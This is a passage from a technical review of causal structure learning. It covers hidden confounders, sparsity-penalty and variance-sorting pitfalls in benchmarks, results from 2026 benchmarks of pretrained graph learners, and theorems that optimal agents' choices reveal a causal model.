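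- The networks can represent the true distributions, and their densities are positive everywhere.
- The true densities have finite entropy.
- Faithfulness holds, and every variable that an intervention could affect does in fact respond.
- The penalty on the number of arrows is small enough.
- There are no hidden common causes.

If the data include a separate experiment on each variable, only the true graph remains. With fewer experiments, it matters which variables are randomised. Suppose the true graph is the fork X ← Y → W. Randomising X changes neither Y nor W, which rules out the chain X → Y → W but not the reversed chain W → Y → X, where X also has no effects. Randomising Y instead would identify the fork, because it is the only one of the three graphs in which both X and W respond.

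### Hidden common causes

A third model also fits the Gaussian pair. Let a hidden variable H with variance 1 affect both, with no arrow between X and Y:

$$X = 0.8H + E_X, \qquad Y = 1.25H + E_Y,$$

where the independent noise terms have variances 0.36 and 0.4375. The variances are again 1 and 2, and the covariance is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The three models make these predictions:

| Model | Mean of X under do(Y=2) | Mean of Y under do(X=2) |
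| --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y | 0 | 2 |
| Y → X | 1 | 0 |
| X ← H → Y | 0 | 0 |

The experiment on Y no longer determines the graph, because X → Y and the hidden-cause model both predict that X will not change. Telling them apart also requires an experiment on X.

This is about the worst case for a method that assumes equal noise variances, because the data look exactly like Y = X + N with unit variances. The method returns X → Y, and nothing in the fit suggests a problem. Some Gaussian models do remain identifiable when their noise terms depend on each other. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances* (Peña, 2018) proves this, but only for a particular family of graphs and still assuming equal variances.

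LiNGAM also loses its guarantee when there is a hidden cause, but a user can detect the problem if all the noise terms are non-Gaussian. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem then implies that the residuals depend on the supposed cause whichever variable is treated as the cause, so neither model passes the independence test. These failures don't reveal the size of the true effect. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models in the presence of confounding latent variables* (Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, 2006) addressed this case soon after the original result.

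Methods that assume additive noise are sensitive to hidden intermediate steps too. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, each with additive noise, then leaving out Z gives

$$Y = g(f(X) + N_1) + N_2.$$

When g is nonlinear, $N_1$ is no longer added to a function of X, so even the correct direction can fail the test. Ni describes recent theorems showing that some directions can be recovered despite hidden variables, but only under further restrictions on the functions and the noise.

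Interventions are the most reliable source of evidence here, because randomising X cuts the link from H to X, so any remaining response in Y is a real effect. But the DCDI theorem no longer applies, because its score also uses the passive records and fits them with a model that has no hidden cause. Suppose that the hidden-cause model is true and the data consist of passive records and an experiment on X. The graph Y → X fits both perfectly, since X and Y are correlated in the records and Y doesn't respond when the experimenter sets X. DCDI would therefore return an arrow that doesn't exist. Adding an experiment on Y also rules out Y → X. Then no DAG on X and Y alone fits all the data, and DCDI returns whichever fits best.

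Other methods model the hidden causes. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) represents them as correlations between Gaussian noise terms and fits these together with the graph by gradient descent. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) proves that a linear system with unmeasured common causes is identifiable if every variable receives at least one intervention that shifts only that variable's mechanism. This demanding requirement may be realistic for gene-editing experiments, but less so for most other systems.

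### Whether the best score belongs to the right graph

Even when data determine the graph up to equivalence in theory, the score may have its optimum at a different graph. For the Gaussian pair, the usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ₁ penalty), favors the wrong direction. The two models have the same likelihood, but the true arrow has weight 1 and the reverse arrow has weight 0.5, so the reverse model has the better score.

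Jin, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentiable Structure Learning*, showed that the penalty can also select a graph outside the right equivalence class. They assumed linear equations, Gaussian noise with unequal variances, no hidden common causes and unlimited data. In their counterexample, the true system is a collider:

$$X_2 = 0.5X_1 - X_3 + N_2,$$

with noise variances 16, 4 and 1 for the three variables. It has two arrows, and their weights add up to 1.5. Exactly the same distribution comes from a model with three arrows:

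$$X_2 = 0.5X_1 + N_2', \qquad X_3 = 0.1X_1 - 0.2X_2 + N_3'.$$

These weights add up to only 0.8, so the wrong graph has the lower ℓ₁ penalty. In that graph, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent only because the direct effect of 0.1 cancels the effect through $X_2$, which is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences, but the ℓ₁ penalty depends on the size of the weights, so it can be lower for a graph whose small weights happen to cancel than for a simpler graph with large weights.

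Counterexamples like this are common. Jin and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs with eight variables and eight arrows on average. For each graph, they computed the DAG that reproduces the distribution under each of the 40,320 possible orderings of the variables. On average, 78% of these DAGs had a smaller ℓ₁ penalty than the true graph. The DAG with the smallest penalty averaged nearly 23 of 28 possible arrows and was never equivalent to the true graph. A better optimiser would not help, because the wrong graph minimises the penalty.

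Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, fixed this by changing the penalty. They kept the likelihood and used a version of the minimax concave penalty, which they call quasi-MCP. An arrow with weight t costs

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda\left(|t| - \dfrac{t^2}{2\delta}\right) & \text{if } |t| < \delta, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\lambda\delta}{2} & \text{if } |t| \geq \delta. \end{cases}$$

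The penalty rises near zero, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow, and then stays flat. Every arrow with a weight above δ adds the same amount, so the penalty in effect counts arrows. In the example from Jin and colleagues, with δ = 0.1, the penalty is λδ for the true graph and 1.5λδ for the three-arrow graph, so the true graph is preferred. But δ has to be small. With δ = 1, the penalty is 0.875λ for the true graph and 0.65λ for the three-arrow graph, so the wrong graph is again preferred.

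For linear Gaussian systems without hidden common causes, Deng and colleagues proved that if λ and δ are small enough, the global optima are exactly the sparsest DAGs that can generate the distribution, with probability approaching 1 as the sample size grows. If faithfulness also holds, these DAGs form the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. The choice of units doesn't matter, because rescaling a variable changes the weights and noise variances but not the arrows. For the Gaussian pair, X → Y and Y → X score equally, as they should.

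The theorem extends to nonlinear and non-Gaussian models under two further conditions. The first is that only finitely many parameter settings produce the true distribution, and that arrow strengths vary smoothly with the parameters. The second is that the parameters stay bounded whenever the fit is close to the best possible. Neural networks can violate the finiteness condition. In a network with rectified linear units, one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the function the network computes. Deng and colleagues say that the conditions can be relaxed. A more practical problem is that the guarantees cover only global optima. Standardising the data made Deng and colleagues' results somewhat worse on graphs with 50 variables. They attribute this to the solver, because standardising doesn't change the global optimum.

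### Perfect prediction and wrong answers

The Gaussian pair is an instance of a more general result. Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into three layers: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what *would have* happened if something had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the layers above. More exactly, the structural causal models whose observational distribution determines the effects of every intervention have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero probability of being one of them.

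Whether a set of models has measure zero depends on how one assigns volumes to such sets. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion without using volumes. They proved that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager", or topologically negligible, set of models.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that the hierarchy theorem also holds for SCMs built from neural networks, however expressive the networks are. It defines a neural causal model as an SCM in which every function is a feedforward network and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1. For variables with finitely many values, such a model can match any SCM in all three layers. But training on observations doesn't single out the matching model, because other neural causal models fit the same observations perfectly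 and give different answers about interventions.

This is compatible with the identifiability theorems, which rely on assumptions that exclude competing models. If the true system is linear with non-Gaussian noise, some model with the arrow reversed still reproduces the data, but its noise enters in a complicated way. LiNGAM assumes that no such model generated the data. Xia and colleagues instead assume that the causal graph is known. Their algorithm checks whether the graph and the observational data together determine a particular effect, and estimates the effect if they do.

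A predictor trained only on passive observations has the same limitation as the neural causal model. Suppose a network learns to predict X from Y in the Gaussian pair. The best prediction is 0.5Y, whichever way the arrow points. If an overseer enters Y = 2 to find out what would happen if someone *set* Y to 2, the network outputs 1, which is right only if Y affects X. Low prediction error therefore can't show that a network represents the world graph with its arrows in the right direction. A network that predicts interventions correctly needed something beyond the fit to passive data, such as a training bias towards simple mechanisms that happens to suit the system.

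Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a lower bound on the remaining error. If two models fit all the observations but disagree about a fraction r of the interventions, any learning method has an expected error of at least r/2 under at least one of the two models. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this bound. They also trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink always went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which colour-based labels disagreed with them. The edits created combinations of colour and shape that never appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out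 test could not have revealed the difference.

### Training data that include experiments

The hierarchy theorem limits what passive data can establish, so it matters whether a predictor's training data are passive. The vault's predictor takes planned actions as an input. If a random number generator chose the actions in its training data, the records are experiments on those actions, and a predictor that is accurate on them accurately predicts the actions' effects. If a guard chose the actions after looking into the vault, the vault's state is a hidden common cause of the action and the next image. In both cases, the records provide little information about interventions that no action in the data performs, such as setting T directly.

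Another option is to train a network on simulated experiments. The network in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) learns from synthetic datasets to predict both the causal graph and the results of interventions from observational data. The theorem still applies, because the network relies on the mix of systems in its simulator, as AVICI does. If that mix contained the two Gaussian models equally often, the prediction with the lowest squared error for X under do(Y=2) would be 0.5, which is wrong for both models.

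Language models learn from reports of experiments. To predict the reported result of a drug trial, a model has to predict the effect of an intervention. The text therefore contains interventional facts, even though the model only reads it, so the hierarchy theorem does not rule out correct answers about the interventions the text describes. But a model can have this information and fail to use it.

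Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with a small transformer trained from scratch on simulated systems. Each question gave the model four records and asked for the value of Y under do(X=x). In the 50 test systems, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X actually raised Y. Raising the share of interventional questions in training from none to all did not reliably improve the predicted direction of the effect when the four records were passive observations. With training entirely on interventional questions, the results depended on the records:

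| Records given with the question | Right direction | Reversed | No clear effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive observations | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Half passive, half experiments on X | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Experiments on X | 41 | 4 | 5 |

The reversals in the top row are unsurprising, since passive records don't identify the effect when there is a hidden common cause. The mixed case is more worrying, because the experimental records contained evidence of the right direction. When Xun deleted the passive records from that model's input, without retraining, the model got the direction right in seven of nine systems. So it had learned to use experimental evidence, but passive correlations in the same input overrode that evidence. At 0.93 billion parameters, the model still reversed the effect in about 32% of systems with mixed records and 6% with experiments alone.

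## How graph learners perform on simulated and real data

Researchers can grade a graph learner only when they know the true graph, so most tests use simulated data. A program draws a random DAG with random weights and noise, generates a dataset from it, and compares the learned graph with the original. A common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn the learned graph into the true one. NOTEARS and GOLEM came very close to the true graph on such tests. They did so even with Gaussian noise of unequal variances, where passive data determine a linear graph only up to Markov equivalence, so some other feature of the simulated data must have revealed the arrows' directions.

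### Sorting by variance

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances of simulated variables can reveal their causal order. In a typical simulation, each variable gets variance from its causes and from added noise, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects. They defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. A varsortability of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, while 0.5 means that variance predicts the order no better than chance.

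In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, with every weight and noise variance equal to 1, the variables have variances 1, 2 and 3. All three directed paths (including the one from X₁ to X₃) go from lower to higher variance, so varsortability is 1. If X₃ is recorded in a unit twice as large, its variance falls to 0.75. Only the path from X₁ to X₂ still goes from lower to higher variance, so varsortability drops to 1/3.

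Benchmarks usually draw weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these absolute values are above 1, which gives the effect more variance than the cause unless other paths offset it. In the linear simulations of Reisach and colleagues, varsortability averaged more than 0.94, and it was above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

Sortnregress is a deliberately simple algorithm designed to test how much this clue helps. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on those before it, with a sparsity penalty to remove weak arrows. It does not search over graphs or impose an acyclicity constraint. On graphs of up to 50 variables with 1,000 records each, it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. Standardising every variable to variance 1 removed the clue, so sortnregress could only guess the order. NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM also became far worse,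 and their graphs no longer matched even the true equivalence class.

The two-variable case shows why least squares follows the variances. The score of X → Y is Var(X) plus the variance of Y that remains after regressing it on X. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{score}(X \to Y) - \text{score}(Y \to X) = \rho^2\left[\operatorname{Var}(X) - \operatorname{Var}(Y)\right],$$

so least squares always makes the lower-variance variable the cause. In the earlier example Y = X + N, Var(X) is 1 and Var(Y) is 2, so the learned arrow flips as soon as a change of units divides Y by more than √2. Someone who records Y in yards instead of feet divides it by three.

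Nonlinear benchmarks have the same weakness. Reisach and colleagues sorted variables by variance and drew every arrow from lower to higher variance. They scored the result with the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong result for how intervening on one affects the other. On one family of sparse graphs, the average SID was 1.9, compared with 22.3 for a random order.

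Standardising the data doesn't remove every such clue. In the chain above, the correlation is about 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and about 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, and standardising changes neither value. The correlations rise along the causal order because a growing share of each variable's variance comes from the variables before it. Guessing that arrows point towards the stronger correlations therefore does better than chance on simulated chains, even though a chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent.

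### Unequal noise variances

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, agreed that these methods fail on standardised data but disputed that varsortability explains the failure. They showed that least squares can fail with three variables even when varsortability is perfect. Suppose A affects B with weight 0.5, A affects C with weight 1, and B affects C with weight 0.5, with noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The variances of A, B and C are then 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, which increase in causal order. The true graph's total squared error is the sum of the noise variances, 2, but reversing the arrow between B and C lowers it to about 1.92. In 100 simulations of this system with a million records each, NOTEARS, equal-variance GOLEM (from an earlier paper led by Ng) and an exhaustive search all returned the wrong graph.

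Their alternative explanation is that least squares needs nearly equal *noise* variances. Standardising divides each variable's noise variance by its total variance, which can make the noise variances very unequal. In simulated 50-variable graphs like those Reisach and colleagues used, all noise variances were equal before standardisation, but afterwards the largest was on average about 2,000 times the smallest. Under either explanation, the method works only if the data happen to be in suitable units, and users can't tell from the data whether they are.

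An obvious remedy is a likelihood that gives each variable its own noise variance. GOLEM has such a version, GOLEM-NV, and Ng and colleagues tested it on graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows. They compared it with two older algorithms that don't use gradient descent on weights. PC works out the graph from tests of conditional independence, and FGES adds and removes arrows greedily to improve a score. Both return an equivalence class, so the comparison used the class of each learned graph. With a million records, and the largest noise variance only twice the smallest, the average SHD was:

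| Method | SHD |
| --- | --- |
| FGES | 0.6 |
| PC | 1.6 |
| Empty graph | 50 |
| GOLEM-NV | 120.3 |

GOLEM-NV performed poorly on these datasets even though their variance order was strong (varsortability was 0.97). Changing the optimiser did not help either. Ng and colleagues used the same kind of likelihood in NOTEARS, DAGMA and two other methods, with a noise ratio of 16. All of them stopped improving after about 10,000 records, and at a million their SHD was still above 70, compared with 5 or 6 for PC and FGES. Four different acyclicity constraints, including the log-determinant from DAGMA, made no useful difference.

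GOLEM-NV seems to go wrong because gradient descent gets stuck in poor local optima. When Ng and colleagues started it from FGES's graph, it ended close to the correct graph. The original GOLEM experiments had started it from the equal-variance version's solution, which was a good starting point because the noise variances differed by a factor of at most 4.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. With 15 variables, non-Gaussian noise and equal noise variances, a version of NOTEARS that assumes equal variances had an average SHD of 1.9, while a version that allows unequal variances had 26.4. Both were tested on the same kind of data, so the second version's harder optimization problem is the likely cause. This limits the practical value of the scale-invariant likelihood from the previous section, because its guarantee applies only to a global optimum.

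### Tests with broken assumptions

Yi, He and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. They ran twelve algorithms on more than 2,400 simulated datasets of 2,000 records each, breaking one of eight assumptions at a time. The table gives the average SHD for ten-variable graphs in the linear setting, where a random graph scored about 26. GES is the greedy search that FGES speeds up.

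| Condition | NOTEARS | PC | GES | Variance sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All assumptions hold | 1.5 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Records depend on earlier ones | 12.2 | 14.5 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| Two groups with different noise | 5.5 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Effects that cancel | 2.7 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
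| Missing data | 2.3 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear effects | 19.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| Standardised variables | 18.0 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 30.7 |

NOTEARS beat PC and GES in every row except the last two, and GOLEM and DAGMA had much the same results. The scoring even favoured PC and GES, since Yi and colleagues assumed that any edge these methods left undirected pointed the right way. PC did much better in the tests by Ng and colleagues, but those used sparser graphs and 500 times as many records.

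However, most of the "broken" simulations still start from a model with equal noise variances and the usual large weights, so they keep much of the variance order. The SID results suggest how much that order helps. With measurement error, variance sorting had an average SID of 11.4, compared with 19.6 for NOTEARS and 17.9 for the best differentiable method. Sorting by variance gave the most accurate causal order, and NOTEARS was better mainly at deciding which arrows to keep. Yi and colleagues also gave each method the settings that worked best on each dataset, which is possible only when the true graph is known.

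The nonlinear methods were also robust to some violations, but standardisation hurt them too. When small neural networks generated the data, NOTEARS-MLP generally beat CAM, an older method that fits a smooth curve for each cause. On standardised versions of the same data, it scored worse than CAM (18.2 against 12.4). GraN-DAG was an exception, as it did no worse after standardisation on another kind of nonlinear data.

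### When variance order is real

Some real systems also have a strong variance order, so varsortability isn't purely a flaw in the simulators. In *Sortability of Time Series Data*, Lohse and Wahl (2024) measured varsortability in two of the few real settings where the causal graph is known. The first was the Causal Chamber, a pair of laboratory devices (a light tunnel and a wind tunnel) whose designers know how each control and sensor affects the others. Varsortability was at least 0.90 in 16 of its 17 datasets and 0.78 in the other. The second was a set of extreme flow measurements from river stations, where the causal order follows the water downstream. Varsortability was below 0.5 on all four river networks and only 0.07 on the Danube, so variance tended to decrease along the causal order.

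Lohse and Wahl hypothesise that noise such as turbulence builds up with distance from the controls in the Causal Chamber, and that a river dampens extreme flows as it widens. In both systems, a variable's scale carries information about the causal order, which standardising would remove. But using that information requires knowing whether variance rises or falls along the causal order, and someone with enough physical knowledge to tell may already know much of the answer to the causal question.

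Sorting variables by variance also doesn't guarantee a good graph. On one Causal Chamber dataset, it had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.25 for a random order and 0.08 for PCMCI+, a time-series relative of PC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that are reported). On the Danube data, sorting in *decreasing* order of variance scored 0.20, while PCMCI+ scored 0.56.

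Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that researchers should treat variance order as a candidate assumption, alongside faithfulness or non-Gaussian noise. None of these assumptions is easy to check, they say, and researchers consider some of them respectable by convention. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind a benchmark and vary them until each method fails. Weichwald also co-wrote the paper that introduced varsortability.

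One of their experiments compared DirectLiNGAM, a successor of LiNGAM that can identify the full graph when the noise is non-Gaussian, with FLOP, a newer search method that estimates only the equivalence class. On random 50-variable graphs with non-Gaussian noise, FLOP still had the lower SHD, even when it picked a graph from its class at random. Random graphs contain many colliders, so their equivalence classes are small and few arrow directions have to be guessed. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains without colliders, where 50 different graphs are equivalent.

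Some simulators now standardise each variable as they generate it, which removes one clue from the benchmark but can create another problem. According to Kugler and colleagues, standardising this way confines the weights to a smaller region, where the data are more often close to violating faithfulness. They conjecture that every choice of simulator favours some algorithms.

### The 2026 benchmarks

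In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on a single simulator. Their benchmark has 1,000 random systems with 10 to 100 variables, 100 models of practical processes such as a household's response to wildfire smoke, and 100 systems built around scientific equations. They tested 18 methods, including AVICI and six newer models pretrained in a similar way. The table gives the average F1 for some of these methods with 1,000 passive records per dataset. GIES extends GES to experimental data. The random control puts the variables in a random order and regresses each on those before it.

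| Method | Random systems | Practical processes | Scientific equations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| SDCD | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
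| Random control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

NOTEARS did no better than the random control on F1. But its graphs contained far fewer errors (an average SHD of 104 on the random systems, compared with 218 for the control) because the control reports many more false arrows. GIES, whose basic approach is older than all the differentiable methods, beat all of them and most of the pretrained models.

More data helped only up to a point. On systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. NOTEARS and DAGMA hardly improved. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 records with experimental ones raised TabCausal's score from 0.47 to 0.53 on the scientific equations but left it at 0.50 on the random systems.

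The pretrained models are also fast. Once loaded, TabCausal takes about 0.2 seconds per graph, while NOTEARS averages 30 seconds and SDCD more than three minutes.

A pretrained model may score well because its simulated training data resembles the test data. Li and colleagues, who also built TabCausal, checked this by testing each model on kinds of graph, mechanism and noise that the model's documentation doesn't list. They compared each model's score with the average of four graph-search methods. FoundCause still scored about 60% higher than that average and TabCausal 22% higher, while AVICI scored 25% lower.

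But all of those test systems were synthetic. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, FoundCause's average F1 fell to 0.21. CDFM came first with 0.39 and TabCausal second with 0.34, so no older method averaged more than 0.34. On the seven datasets that include experiments, TabCausal led with 0.46 when it could use the experimental records. Many of the published graphs come from expert judgement, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the graphs themselves.

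Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-FM*, reported better results with another pretrained model. DAG-FM repeatedly picks a variable that affects none of the others, chooses its causes and removes it, so its output never contains a cycle. Its training simulator standardises each variable as it generates it, to remove clues from the variances. On simulated systems with mixed mechanisms, DAG-FM had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for FoundCause and 0.54 for TabCausal, though the test systems came from the same family as DAG-FM's training data. It also found more accurate causal orders than ten older methods, except on linear non-Gaussian data, where DirectLiNGAM's assumptions hold exactly and it was more accurate.

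Chen and colleagues then used two real datasets. The Sachs data contain 7,466 measurements of 11 variables in a protein signalling network for which biologists have published a reference graph. The Causal Chamber data contain 10,000 records of 20 variables.

| Method | Sachs precision | Sachs recall | Sachs F1 | Chamber precision | Chamber recall | Chamber F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
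| DAG-FM | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| TabCausal | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| FoundCause | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

AVICI ran out of memory on both datasets, and the comparison on real data included no older algorithms. Older algorithms did not do well on Sachs in earlier tests either. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 on Sachs, close to chance, and no algorithm they tried consistently outperformed the others.

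The percentage scores on Sachs are consistent with a reference graph of 20 arrows, of which DAG-FM found 7 and missed 13. It also added 6 arrows that are not in the reference. That makes 19 errors if a reversed arrow counts as one missing and one false. By the same count, an empty graph would make 20 errors, and TabCausal made 24.

The Causal Chamber results are much better. The scores are consistent with DAG-FM finding 20 of 39 true arrows and adding 6 false ones. But a user who doesn't know the true graph can't tell which 6 of the 26 reported arrows are false. If each reported arrow had an independent 77% chance of being right, a path of three would be correct only 46% of the time. The missing arrows matter just as much. If the graph omits an arrow from a common cause to one of two variables, a user who relies on the graph to choose what to adjust for may mistake the correlation between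 those variables for an effect of one on the other.

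## Proofs that capable agents must encode a causal model

The graph learners tested above need records of the variables, and nobody recorded D and T in the vault. But if a system makes good decisions there under many different conditions, its choices contain information about both variables. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent chooses optimally under a rich enough set of interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its success. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so the theorem applies to any architecture and training method.

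### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose an agent bets for or against Y = 1, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before betting, it sees only a number q, which an experimenter gives it. The experimenter then forces Y to 0 with probability q, and otherwise Y takes its usual value. The chance that Y = 1 is therefore (1 − q) P(Y=1), and an agent that maximises its expected winnings bets on Y = 1 as long as this chance is above one half.

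The experimenter raises q from zero, and the agent switches sides at q = 0.2. At that point the two bets are equally good, so

$$(1-0.2)\,P(Y=1) = 0.5, \qquad P(Y=1) = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625.$$

The experimenter has learned this probability without ever observing Y. Repeating the procedure while setting a second variable, X, shows whether X affects Y:

| Setting of X | Value forced on Y | Agent switches at | Inferred P(Y=1) |
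| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 0 | q = 0.2 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 |
| do(X=1) | 0 | q = 0.375 | 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 |
| do(X=0) | 1 | q = 1/6 | 1 − 0.5/(5/6) = 0.4 |

With X set to 0, the agent bets against Y = 1 from the start. Forcing Y to 0 would never change that bet, so the experimenter forces Y to 1 instead and solves (1 − q) P(Y=0) = 0.5.

Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, so X affects Y. If the two have no hidden common cause, the agent's bets on Y also determine how often X equals 1, even though it never bet on X. With r = P(X=1), the first row gives 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.625, so r = 0.5625.

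An arrow from Y to X would not show up. The winnings depend only on Y, so setting X would leave the bets on Y unchanged, just as if the two were unrelated.

### The general theorem

Richens and Everitt use "utility" for the quantity that the agent tries to maximise. They prove that for almost every decision problem that meets four conditions, the agent's optimal choices determine the DAG and the joint distribution over all direct and indirect causes of the utility. The choices must be optimal under every mixture of *local* interventions. A local intervention applies a fixed function to a variable's value, regardless of the values of other variables. For instance, it might flip the value or set it to a constant. A mixture applies one such intervention at random, as the experimenter did with probability q. Hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts as a local intervention.

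The conditions are:

- The agent's decision does not change anything else that affects the utility. Betting and classification qualify, but steering a car does not.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the interventions.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables exist.
- The variables include all common causes. The agent need not observe them, but it must choose well when someone intervenes on them.

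The first condition excludes most control problems, but later work removes it. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) describes extensions, developed with K. Mohan, to sequences of decisions and to decisions that act through the environment. One example is a sprinkler controller whose utility depends on how wet the lawn is.

In the proof, the observer works backwards from the utility. She starts with a variable that affects the utility directly, fixes all the others and finds the agent's switching point, which gives the first variable's probabilities. Changing a fixed variable's value alters these probabilities only if that variable is a direct cause of the first. Once she knows the first variable's mechanism, she can calculate how its causes affect the utility and repeat the procedure for each of them.

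"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, but the vault is one of them. Suppose an agent bets on whether the camera image shows a diamond. While the diamond is there, the image shows one whether or not anyone has tampered, so no bet on the image reveals how often tampering happens in that case. A world in which the diamond's presence made tampering more likely would produce the same bets, so the bets can't rule out an arrow from D to T. They do reveal the probability of tampering once the diamond is gone, which is what the owner most needs to know. The exception would disappear if genuine and faked feeds glitched at slightly different rates, but engineered systems often contain exact rules like C = max(D, T).

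This does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's choices under interventions are a kind of interventional data. The limits on causal discovery therefore also apply to agents. Passive records of the Gaussian pair do not determine which way its arrow points, so no training method can use those records alone to produce an agent guaranteed to adapt to interventions on both variables. Richens and Everitt make this point by describing transfer learning, where a model has to work on data that differ from its training data, as a hidden causal discovery problem.

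### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for agents with bounded *regret*, which is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best possible. If the bound is 0.1, the agent may take either bet whenever their expected winnings differ by at most 0.1. A switch at q = 0.2 then implies only that

$$|2 \times 0.8\,P(Y=1) - 1| \leq 0.1,$$

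so P(Y=1) lies between 0.5625 and 0.6875. The same calculation puts the probability between 0.72 and 0.88 under do(X=1) and between 0.34 and 0.46 under do(X=0). These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still be sure that X affects Y. With a regret bound of 0.3, the ranges become 0.56 to 1 and 0.22 to 0.58, and the arrow is no longer certain.

The general result has the same form. When regret is small, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows whose effects are too weak to distinguish from the error. Conversely, a companion theorem shows that an approximate causal model is enough to choose with low regret under interventions, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

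They tested the procedure in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. The simulated agent calculated the optimal decision and chose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test checks the mathematics for two variables and doesn't involve a trained network.

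### Goals in place of interventions

Testing an agent under interventions on every relevant variable is demanding. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see its current state. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach s, take action a, and land in s′ on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

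The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n, meaning that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to estimate every transition probability in the environment.

To find p, the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Both require it to return to s and take action a, say, 20 times:

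1. Start with action a, and then land in s′ *at most* k times out of 20.
2. Start with some other action b, and then land in s′ *more than* k times out of 20.

The agent can't influence where action a leads, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option. Its first action reveals its choice. As the observer raises k from zero, the agent switches from the second option to the first when k reaches the median number of successes.

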